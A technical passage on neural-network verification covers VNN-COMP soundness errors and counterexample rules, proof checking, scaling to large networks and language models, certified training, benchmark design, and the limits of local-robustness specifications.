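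The shared library also weakens a common check on verdicts, which is whether several tools agree. On these networks, two of the field's leading verifiers ran the same faulty code and agreed on a wrong answer.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no wrong "safe" verdicts, although neither supports the vision transformers. This is limited evidence that they are sound, because a verifier that runs out of time also gives no wrong verdict. PyRAT found none of the planted counterexamples, and on the ordinary queries for one group of convolutional networks it proved 12.5% safe, compared with 32.5% for α,β-CROWN. On the plain fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, no verifier gave a wrong "safe" verdict.

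### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Running the network on a counterexample tests whether an "unsafe" verdict is correct, but the result can depend on the computer. In the 2025 competition, the organisers found that some counterexamples violated the condition on the machine that produced them but not on the machine that checked them. Kaulen and colleagues attribute the difference to rounding and report that they had not seen the problem in earlier years.

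They therefore scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting a counterexample if its output came within $10^{-6}$ of a violation. The number of results they counted as incorrect rose from 62 to 495:

| Tool | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, tolerance $10^{-6}$ | Change in accepted "safe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | −382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | −18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | −19 |
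| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | −12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | −2 |

These counts mix different kinds of failure. A result counts as incorrect if the tool reports "unsafe" without a valid counterexample, which may be only a fault in the output file. It also counts as incorrect if the tool reports "safe" but another tool produces a valid counterexample, and this is the dangerous error in a safety component.

As the last column shows, all 433 additional incorrect results are "safe" verdicts that the looser rule turned into errors. For each tool, the number of accepted "safe" verdicts fell by exactly as much as the number of incorrect results rose, while the number of accepted "unsafe" verdicts didn't change. Some of the 433 may be correct proofs of the original condition, but most came from SobolBox, whose "safe" verdicts are based on sampling and aren't proofs.

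A tolerance can cause a correct proof to be counted as an error, because it changes the property being checked. The network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 never returns more than 1, so a proof of that claim is correct. But with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, an output of exactly 1 counts as a violation. One tool could then prove the exact claim while another refutes the version with the tolerance, and both results would be correct.

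For 2026, Ladner and colleagues changed the rule so that the counterexample's input must lie exactly within the limits and the organisers compute its output with fixed software versions on a CPU. If the output violates the condition exactly, the counterexample overrules any "safe" verdict from another tool. If it only comes within $10^{-4}$ of a violation, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but other tools' "safe" verdicts stand. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output is itself rounded, so a borderline case can still change when run elsewhere.

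Under the new rule, NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results and nnenum had 58, the most after Agate. PyRAT, NNV and three other tools had none. A tool with no recorded errors may still have given wrong "safe" verdicts, because these are noticed only if another tool finds a counterexample or the organisers know the answer in advance.

Vibecheck, one of the tools with a clean record, came second overall. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. If developers can build verifiers that quickly, reviewing each one's source code becomes a less practical way to decide whether to trust it, and checking each answer separately becomes more useful.

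### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier gives a counterexample with an "unsafe" verdict, and it can give a written proof with a "safe" verdict for a short, independent program to check. That program doesn't need information about how the verifier chose its splits or tuned its bounds.

For the claim that $y$ is below 2.5 in the two-unit example, the proof lists the three final cases from DeepSplit's search and shows how the limits on the inputs give each bound:

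- If $z_1 \le 0$, then $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, which is at most $\tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1$. Half of $x_1 \le 1$ plus half of $-x_2 \le 1$ gives $y \le 2$.
- If $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \le 0$, then $y = x_1 + x_2$. Adding $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$ gives $y \le 2$.
- If both are at least zero, then $y = 2x_1$. Doubling $x_1 \le 1$ gives $y \le 2$.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every combination of signs, that the enclosing line in the first case is valid, and that each sum of inequalities gives the stated bound. It can do all this with exact fractions.

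As in β-CROWN, any non-negative multipliers for the inequalities give a valid bound, so a GPU can search for good ones with ordinary rounded arithmetic. The checker then converts them to fractions and recomputes the bound exactly. If rounding made the multipliers slightly worse, the exact bound may fail to prove the claim, but it can't prove a false one.

The size of a proof and the time needed to check it depend mainly on the number of cases. If the first bound settles a query, the proof is one short calculation. Clip-and-Verify needed 1.1 billion cases to prove one certificate for a drone's controller. If half of those were final cases and the proof used 100 bytes for each, it would take up 55 gigabytes. The checker would also have to compute bounds through the whole network for every final case, using exact fractions, which are much slower than GPU arithmetic and grow longer with each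 layer. Proofs of this kind are therefore most practical for small networks and for queries that need few splits.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing verifiers (they cite Isac and colleagues, 2022) are each tied to one underlying verifier, so they can't be used to check most other tools. The competition doesn't require proofs for "safe" verdicts, and Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal.

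A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it is still about the real-number network. The proof covers the deployed program only if it allows for that program's rounding and the checker reads the same weights that the program loads.

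## How large a network can be verified

Complete verification has no fixed size limit. In the 2026 competition, four tools proved most of the queries about VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But only two tools proved anything about a network with 275 parameters that models a simulated drone and its controller.

### Results for networks of different sizes

The competition groups related queries into benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues publish every tool's results on each one. The next table shows the results for α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026 and, as Kaulen and colleagues report, in 2025. A query counts as solved if the tool either proved the condition or found a counterexample.

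| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Allowed inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | Ring-shaped regions of states | About 27 s | 68 | 12 | 100% |
| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | Box around variants of one sentence | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Collision networks (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Part of the space of encounters | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 100% |
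| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Every value ± 1/255 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to an image | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Small changes to an image | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | The whole square [−2, 2]² | 10 min | 20 | 12 | 100% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | From one changed pixel to all of them | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 100% |

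ResNets are convolutional classifiers in which some connections skip layers. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are sets of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes, respectively. Vision transformers classify images using attention, the operation at the core of language models. The lattice networks are artificial and compute minimums and maximums of linear functions.

The share of instances solved does not fall as the parameter count rises. It is lowest for the vision transformers, even though VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters.

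Verifiers have improved a great deal on networks of a given size. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries about the collision networks, some of which once took days, and PyRAT proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds. Faster hardware accounts for some of the speedup. Verifiers can also handle larger networks than before. By 2020, Henriksen and Lomuscio could use VeriNet on a CIFAR-10 classifier with more than 50,000 ReLUs.

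### What makes a query hard

A verifier splits on ReLUs or inputs, not on parameters, and a network's ReLU and parameter counts can be very different. VGG16's first layer has 1,792 parameters, but it applies them at every position in the image, which produces 3.2 million ReLU inputs. A later layer has 103 million parameters, about three quarters of the total, but feeds 4,096 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs.

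Most of those ReLUs may also be stable. Take a unit in the first layer with weights $w_k$ whose input is $z$ at the original example. If every network input can change by up to $\epsilon$, the unit's input ranges over

$$z \pm \epsilon \sum_k |w_k|$$

The unit is unstable only if $|z|$ is smaller than $\epsilon \sum_k |w_k|$. A larger $\epsilon$, more inputs or larger weights make this more likely. Suppose a unit reads all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, and its weights have an average absolute value of 0.02. Then $z$ can move by up to 0.24 in either direction for $\epsilon = 1/255$, and by up to 1.9 for $\epsilon = 8/255$. If only one pixel can change, its three colour values, with weights of this size, can move $z$ by at most 0.06, even if each can take any value from 0 to 1.

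The easiest VGG16 queries, which change only a single pixel, are much easier than the network's size suggests. Each first-layer unit reads a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, so one pixel affects at most 576 of the 3.2 million units, and the rest keep a known, constant value. The affected area grows in later layers, but many of the changes stay too small to switch a unit on or off. Other queries allow changes to every pixel. α,β-CROWN proved these too, but the benchmark's description doesn't give the size of the changes, so these results are hard to compare with those on CIFAR.

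The lattice networks are easy for a different reason. They have only two inputs, which suits input splitting, and five tools solved all 32 queries. Input splitting also suits a benchmark of image generators, each joined to a second network that estimates the distance to a car in the generated image. These networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 queries.

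A query can be hard even when the network has few inputs. The drone network has six inputs, but each query covers a wide region of possible states, and the region's edges depend on another learned function. NNV found nine of the 12 counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, but neither proved any queries.

The ReluSplitter benchmark comes closest to isolating the effect of unstable units, because it rewrites networks to add these units without changing the networks' outputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its queries. PyRAT solved 78% of them, compared with every query about the original collision networks, even though the rewritten queries had three times the original time limit. The collision networks are only one of the benchmark's four sources, so the other three may account for part of this drop.

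Claims that hold by a narrow margin also take longer to prove. For the network that computes the larger of two numbers, a verifier that splits only the first input needs at least 10 halvings near the corner (1, 1) to prove that the output is below 1.001, and at least 20 to prove that it is below 1.000001. Benchmark designers sometimes choose narrow margins on purpose. For one power-grid benchmark, the designers used a simple attack to adjust the size of the input changes and the limit on the output, and kept queries for which the attack found no counterexample.

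### Training networks to be verifiable

The weights determine how many units are unstable, so developers can make a network easier to verify when they train it. Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on each example. Adversarial training attacks each example and reduces the loss at the worst input the attack finds. This makes the network harder to attack, but the attack may miss worse inputs. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the loss over the whole input set.

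The simplest way to compute that bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which is the interval arithmetic described earlier. A layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ takes a box with centre $\mu$ and half-widths $r$ to a box with

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. At the output, let $u_j$ be the upper bound on $y_j - y_c$, the amount by which a wrong class $j$ could beat the correct class $c$. The training loss is

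$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{u_j}\Big)$$

which is small only if the bounds show that the correct class wins by a clear margin throughout the box. The calculation takes about twice as long as running the network. Training usually starts with a box of zero width and widens it gradually, because the bounds for an untrained network are too loose to learn from.

Interval bounds are usually loose, but training can change the network so that they become tight. Consider a variant of the two-unit example with an adjustable weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

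$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + w x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - w x_2)$$

The true maximum of $y$ over the box is 2 for every such $w$. The interval bound is $2(1 + w)$, which falls from 4 to 2 as $w$ falls from 1 to 0, so training on this bound would push $w$ towards zero. At $w = 0$ the bound is exact, but the true maximum is still 2, and $y$ no longer depends on $x_2$, which the network might have needed.

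Current methods try to limit this loss of accuracy. MTL-IBP, which Ladner and colleagues credit to De Palma and colleagues (2024), minimises a weighted average of the two losses,

$$(1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{attack}} + \kappa\, L_{\text{IBP}}$$

With $\kappa = 0$ this is adversarial training, and with $\kappa = 1$ it is pure IBP. A small $\kappa$ makes tight interval bounds less of a priority in training, so the verifier has more work to do. CORA instead replaces the intervals with zonotopes, the sets that DeepZ uses, which can represent the fact that two units depend on the same input.

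Konstantin Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train six convolutional networks for the 2026 competition and describes their accuracy as state of the art. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

| Images and $\epsilon$ | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
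|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Training for robustness greatly reduces accuracy. Classifiers trained without any robustness requirement exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 8/255, which are hard to see, misclassifies more than 40% of unchanged images and is provably robust on only about a third of all images.

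The timeouts matter most for the first two networks in the table, because they leave open which one is more robust. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points below the standard one's, but if every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%.

The networks trained for 8/255 had the fewest timeouts, although their input boxes are four times as wide. Training for a wider box probably constrains the weights more and leaves fewer unstable units. Training can therefore matter more than the width of the box, but these networks are easier to verify partly because they are much worse classifiers.

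### How the choice of queries shapes the scores

The next table gives the main ranking for 2026, which covers 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. A second ranking with six more benchmarks had the same top three.

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
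| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 |

The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, however many queries it leaves unsolved. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of all queries, but this isn't the share it would solve on networks in general, because each benchmark's designers choose its queries.

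The choice of images strongly affected the results on Kaulen's networks. On the full test sets, α,β-CROWN reached a verdict for 95% of the images. For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 images, of which 18 had timed out and another 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. With the competition's limit of six minutes per query, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of these queries and still received the full 100 points, because no other tool did better.

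The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes every image that plain CROWN could prove robust, so the 80% solved share understates how often α,β-CROWN would succeed on an ordinary test image. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting, proved none of the CIFAR-100 queries. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 of the 121 queries that α,β-CROWN proved. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, which may also have limited its results on the larger networks.

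Filtering can also hide a tool's mistakes. For the vision transformers, the designers removed images that CROWN-style bounds could easily prove robust and images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. A tool that returned "safe" for every remaining query would probably get a perfect score. ACT reported all 200 queries as safe, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. On the CIFAR-100 networks, where the designers left some counterexamples in, ACT solved only 24.5%. Its result on the transformers could be correct, but the benchmark can't confirm it and, according to its own description, may not expose unsound tools. The result still affected the scores, since α,β-CROWN lost 38.5 points on this benchmark, more than on all the others combined.

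The time limits follow from the rules, which allow six hours in total per benchmark, although a few benchmarks exceed that. A designer who wants more queries therefore has to give each one less time. A safety engineer with one important query could let a verifier run for a week.

An engineer with a new network also lacks some of the competitors' advantages. Developers may tune their tools for each benchmark, though Ladner and colleagues list less tuning as a goal for future rounds. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool runs without such tuning. Participants also propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which to include in the main ranking. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks.

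### Weaker guarantees for larger networks

Complete verification of a large network often takes too long. Several other methods scale better, but each gives up part of the guarantee.

A verifier that skips splitting still produces valid proofs but is no longer complete. SuperSimple, one such verifier, refuted 85% as many queries as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many. Most counterexamples in the competition are easy to find, while most proofs need splitting or better bounds.

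**Randomised smoothing.** This method replaces the network with a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and the most common class appears with probability $p$, which is above ½. The new classifier then returns the same class for every input within a distance of

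$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. Distance here means the square root of the sum of squared changes.

To see why, imagine shifting the input by a distance $R$ in some direction. The shift does the most damage if the network returns the class on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, and a different class on the other side. The probability of the original class then falls from $p$ to

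$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma\big)$$

which stays above ½ as long as $R$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

The argument doesn't use anything about the network's structure, so it works for a network of any size or type. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so the deployed system has to run the network many times for each decision. The value of $p$ is also an estimate, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The best possible result from 100,000 runs is that all the noisy copies get the same class. In that case $p$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives $R = 3.8\sigma$. If the method fails to give a guarantee, it doesn't produce a counterexample.

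The protected set is a ball of radius $R$, which covers little of a box in high dimensions. A box that allows changes of $\epsilon$ in each of $d$ inputs fits inside the ball only if $\epsilon\sqrt{d} \le R$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and the best possible result, $\epsilon$ can be at most about 4.4/255 for a CIFAR image but only 0.6/255 for a VGG16 image. More noise increases the radius but also makes the images harder to classify.

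NNV and n2v include methods based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past outcomes to bound new ones. The simplest version draws $m$ random inputs from the allowed set, runs the network on each, and records the largest output. If one more input comes from the same distribution, each of the $m + 1$ inputs is equally likely to produce the largest output. The probability that the new output exceeds the recorded maximum is therefore at most $1/(m+1)$, or one in a thousand after 999 runs.

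This also works for any network, but the guarantee no longer covers every input, and it doesn't apply to inputs that an attacker chooses or that come from a different distribution. Random samples can miss a dangerous region. If a violation requires 50 particular input variables to be in the upper halves of their ranges, uniform sampling finds it about once in $10^{15}$ samples. The competition has no separate verdict for probabilistic guarantees, so some of the "safe" results from these two tools may not be proofs.

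**Compositional proofs.** In assume-guarantee reasoning, a verifier splits a network into parts and proves a claim about each. With two parts, it proves that the first maps every allowed input into some intermediate set, and that the second maps everything in that set to an acceptable output. Each proof involves a smaller network, and together they prove the original condition for every allowed input. One of the papers that Ladner and colleagues cite for NeuralSAT uses this approach.

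A suitable intermediate set can be hard to find. In the original two-unit example, suppose the cut comes just after the ReLUs. If the intermediate set only bounds each unit's output between 0 and 2, the second proof can show only that $y$ is at most 4. If the set also includes the inequality $a_1 + a_2 \le 2$, the second proof gives the exact limit of 2. A poor choice makes a true claim impossible to prove, so the method, though sound, is complete only if something guarantees a good choice. Describing the exact intermediate set always works in principle, but for a large network it can be as hard as the original problem.

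### The gap to large language models

Language models with published sizes, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025), have reached about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 has and 13 million times as many as the larger of the competition's vision transformers. As with other networks, the parameter count is only part of what makes verification difficult.

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG16, but it applies the same weights to each of up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. It represents each token with 768 numbers, so a full-length text gives it 786,432 inputs, about five times as many as VGG16. Its feed-forward layers contain 38 million nonlinear units for a text of that length, nearly three times as many as VGG16.

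Some of the obstacles are purely computational. To bound the units in one feed-forward layer, backward substitution needs a formula for each unit in terms of the inputs. For a full-length text in GPT-2, this means 3.1 million formulas with 786,432 coefficients each, which take up about ten terabytes in single precision. For a text of eight tokens, the formulas would take up only 0.6 gigabytes. The GPUs in the competition have 24 gigabytes of memory. A verifier can process the formulas in batches, which saves memory but not time. Errors also build up over many layers. A model that writes a long answer must also run once for each new token, with its earlier output as part of the input.

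Better hardware and tighter bounds would reduce these problems but would not remove the ones that come from attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a score for every token it can attend to, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average information from those tokens. Each score is a sum of products in which both factors depend on the input.

One split makes a ReLU exact, but the product of two varying quantities isn't linear on any box, however small. If the two factors have ranges of width $d_1$ and $d_2$, even the tightest convex enclosure of the product is off by up to

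$$\frac{d_1 d_2}{4}$$

Halving both ranges cuts this error to a quarter, but no finite number of splits cuts it to zero, so the argument that branch and bound must end no longer applies. A verifier can still prove a claim that holds with some margin, but it may run forever on one that only just holds.

Converting scores into weights adds a dependency problem. Suppose a model reads two tokens, and both scores range from −1 to 1. Each weight can then be between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens carry the value 1, their weighted average is always 1, because the weights add up to 1. A verifier that bounds the weights separately computes a range of 0.24 to 1.76 for that average.

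Language models also normalise the values in each layer, which means dividing by a quantity that depends on the input. The vision transformer benchmark uses batch normalisation instead, which is a fixed linear operation after training. Its models have only two or three layers and split each image into four or 16 patches, which serve as tokens. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 queries undecided.

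Some non-ReLU operations cause less trouble. The power-grid networks include sines, cosines and sigmoids (smooth S-shaped functions), and α,β-CROWN solved 68 of their 69 queries. It can split the range of these functions at any point, and the error shrinks quickly as the pieces get smaller. Functions that jump are harder to bound. The competition's traffic-sign classifiers use a unit that returns −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. An enclosure of this unit has a gap of 2 at zero, however narrow the range around it, whereas the gap for a ReLU shrinks with the range. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 traffic-sign queries, and no tool proved any of the others.

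*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that can handle GPT-2 by giving up strict proof. It approximates how the outputs respond to small changes in the numbers that represent the text, then multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5 and changes of up to 0.002, it certified that the predicted next token stays the same for 54% of 50 texts. Sampling or an attack found counterexamples to some of these certificates. Raising the factor to 2 removed the known errors but reduced the certified share to 40%.

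With the higher factor of 2, 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, BERT-tiny, produced no known errors. However, the tests used only 150 different texts, each with three sizes of change, and an error counted only if the search found a counterexample. Because the factor comes from these experiments and not from a theorem, it might be too small for other texts or a larger model.

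## What a set of inputs around an example leaves out

Local robustness, the usual specification for an image classifier, covers a small box of inputs around one example. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's version requires the network to return the example's correct label throughout the box. A network can meet this specification for every image in a test set and still fail in use. The next camera image may lie outside every box, or the correct label may change inside one. An everyday change such as a small rotation can move an image out of its box, and whoever trained the network may have hidden a trigger outside every box.

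### Proofs about chosen examples

Someone has to choose the examples, and they often choose only a few. Kaulen and colleagues report that the designers of the competition's traffic-sign benchmark picked three random test images for each of three networks and combined them with five values of $\epsilon$, which makes 45 queries. The signs belong to 43 classes, so the queries about each network cover at most three of them. Proving all three images robust would also be weak evidence about other images, because a network that is robust on only 37% of images would pass such a test about one time in 20.

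Larger samples give better estimates. α,β-CROWN certified one of Konstantin Kaulen's networks on 66.04% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If the images in service come from the same source as the test images, the share α,β-CROWN could certify is probably within one percentage point of that figure. The user can't determine from this estimate whether the next image is one it could certify.

A system could instead run the verifier on each new image as it arrives, if the verifier were fast enough. But the new image has no label, so the proof can show only that the network gives nearby images the same class, which is also true of many misclassified images.

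When the inputs have a plain meaning, engineers can write specifications that don't start from an example. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from 400 to 800 sensor readings. Some of the queries for these networks are "if-then" rules, which require the estimate to stay in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges. The robustness queries cover much less, since they vary only 2 to 16 readings around a test point and hold the rest fixed. Nobody can write an if-then rule like this for an image classifier, because no list of pixel ranges describes a stop sign.

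### Comparing two runs over the whole input space

Global robustness removes the examples by comparing the network's outputs on two inputs, both of which can lie anywhere in the input space. The most obvious version requires any two inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other to get the same class. No useful classifier meets it, because wherever two classes meet, there are inputs on either side of the boundary that are as close together as one likes. A workable version limits how much the output can change:

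$$|x_k - x'_k| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |f(x) - f(x')| \le \delta$$

Another version exempts inputs on which the network is unsure.

The two-unit network from the earlier sections has this property with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$. In each of its linear regions, changing each input by at most 0.1 changes the output $y$ by at most 0.2. The property covers every pair of nearby points in the box.

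To prove it, a verifier has to analyse two copies of the network side by side. That doubles the number of ReLUs, so the worst-case number of cases rises from $2^N$ to $2^{2N}$, its square. The first bounds are also poor. With Neurify's parallel lines, $y$ is at most $x_1 + 2$ and the second copy's output $y'$ is at least $x'_1$, so

$$y - y' \;\le\; x_1 - x'_1 + 2 \;\le\; 2.1$$

which is more than ten times the true limit. The two inputs are close together, but the relaxation lets one copy sit on its upper lines while the other sits on its lower ones.

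The wide input range adds to the difficulty. If every pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, the input to the CIFAR unit from the previous section can change by 31 instead of 0.24, and almost every unit in the first layer becomes unstable. Complete proofs of global robustness are therefore most realistic for small networks with few inputs.

Verifiers can save some computation by exploiting the fact that the copies are identical. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard query language, users had to merge the copies into one file, which kept verifiers from sharing bounds between them. In VNN-LIB 2.0, users can declare that two networks are equal. Roy and colleagues expect this to make verification much more efficient but give no running times.

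Global robustness also says nothing about whether the answers are right. A network that returns the same output for every input satisfies it perfectly.

### When the right answer changes inside the box

A box can be too small for a proof to be informative, or so large that the network ought to change its answer somewhere inside (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*). Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether the boxes researchers use are too large in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for inputs whose true class has changed while the network's answer has not, which they called invariance-based adversarial examples.

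The experiment used MNIST digits, whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With $\epsilon = 0.4$, a white stroke can fade to 0.6 and a black background pixel can brighten to 0.4, which is enough to weaken one stroke and sketch in another. For each of 100 random test images, an algorithm searched the other classes for the closest training image, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then used that image to alter the test image by at most $\epsilon$ per pixel. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand.

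Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a digit other than the original. On the unaltered images, the evaluators were unanimous for 98 out of 100. The table gives the share of altered images that people saw as a different digit:

| Largest change per pixel | Altered by the algorithm | Altered by hand |
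|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues ran these images through a network that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019 with a proof of robustness. The proof guarantees the correct label for at least 87% of the MNIST test images, even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.4. On the 100 images altered by the algorithm, the network returned the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the human label only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the images altered by hand, it matched the human label 12% of the time.

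People relabelled 37% and 88% of the images, so a network that never changed its answer would get almost exactly these scores. The scores therefore mostly measure the specification. Because the specification required the original label for every image, the proof, though correct, established that the network gives the wrong answer on many of them.

Training for robustness made the problem worse. When people relabelled one of the algorithm's images at 0.4, an ordinary network gave the new label 51% of the time. Five networks with defences did so 8% to 27% of the time, although some of those defences were not designed for changes of this kind. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

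Test accuracy doesn't reveal whether a network keeps its answer when the right answer changes. Tramèr and colleagues show why with an artificial task. A simplified version has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the true class is the sign of $x_1$. In the collected data, $x_1$ is always 0.5 or −0.5, while $x_2$ is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as $x_1$. A network that uses only $x_2$ gets nearly every test example right and provably keeps its answer when each input changes by up to 0.99. But a change of slightly more than 0.5 can flip the sign of $x_1$, making the network's answer wrong.

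The mistake could show up as a contradiction between specifications. If two examples with different labels differ by at most $2\epsilon$ in every pixel, their boxes overlap, and no network can satisfy both specifications. But this only reveals the mistake if the test set contains such a pair, and the altered digits don't look like anything in MNIST, whose images are all centred and straightened.

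Choosing a better measure of distance does not fully solve this problem either. If a distance always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes, then giving each new input the class of its nearest labelled example would classify every input correctly. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. In practice, someone has to look at the extreme images in the box and judge whether the label still fits.

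For photographs, the boxes that verifiers can handle are usually smaller than those that cause this problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet results described earlier use values from 1/255 to 8/255. At that size, the label probably stays correct throughout the box, but the box contains few of the changes that occur in ordinary camera use.

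### Camera movement, rotation and weather

Shifting a sharp black-and-white image by one pixel switches pixels along its edges between 0 and 1. An $\epsilon$-box around the original that includes the shifted image therefore needs $\epsilon = 1$, and that box contains every possible image. Letting each pixel change independently describes movement poorly, because movement changes many pixels by large, coordinated amounts.

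The MetaRoom benchmark instead gives each pixel its own limits. Its networks sort images of indoor objects into 20 classes. Its designers use detailed three-dimensional scans of the rooms to compute the image at each camera position in a small range. The lowest and highest values that each pixel takes across these images define the box. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the camera moves along one axis by distances such as $10^{-5}$ metres, a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. The images are 56 pixels wide, so if the camera's view spans 60 degrees, that turn is about one four-thousandth of a pixel.

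As the camera moves along one axis, the image traces a single curve through a space of 5,376 dimensions. The box around that curve lets every pixel vary separately, so it consists almost entirely of images that no camera position produces. The verifier can prove so little because it has to prove the label for those images too, and the box widens quickly as the movement grows.

Dividing the movement into short steps becomes impractical when the camera can move in several ways at once. A box for movements of $10^{-5}$ metres either way covers $2 \times 10^{-5}$ metres, so 500 boxes cover a centimetre in one direction, which is manageable. But a real camera can move in three directions and turn about three axes. Covering a centimetre in each direction and a quarter of a degree about each axis, with 500 steps for each, takes $500^6$ boxes, or about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$.

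Changes in weather are even harder to specify than camera rotation. Geometry gives a formula for how an image changes when the camera turns, but no comparable formula converts a clear photograph of a street into an image of the same street in fog.

### Putting a generator in front of the network

A generator is a network that learns from real images to turn a few numbers into a new image. Placed in front of the classifier or controller, it lets the specification set limits on those numbers instead of on pixels. If $g$ is the generator, $f$ the network under test and $Z$ a box of generator inputs, the verifier treats the two as one larger network and proves

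$$f(g(z)) \text{ meets the condition for every } z \text{ in } Z$$

Three of the benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe work this way:

| Benchmark | What the box limits | Network under test | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | Distance to a car, plus four numbers for the surroundings | Distance estimator | The estimate is close to the requested distance |
| Aircraft taxiing | Sideways position, heading error, plus two numbers for the surroundings | Steering controller | The output is close to a given linear formula |
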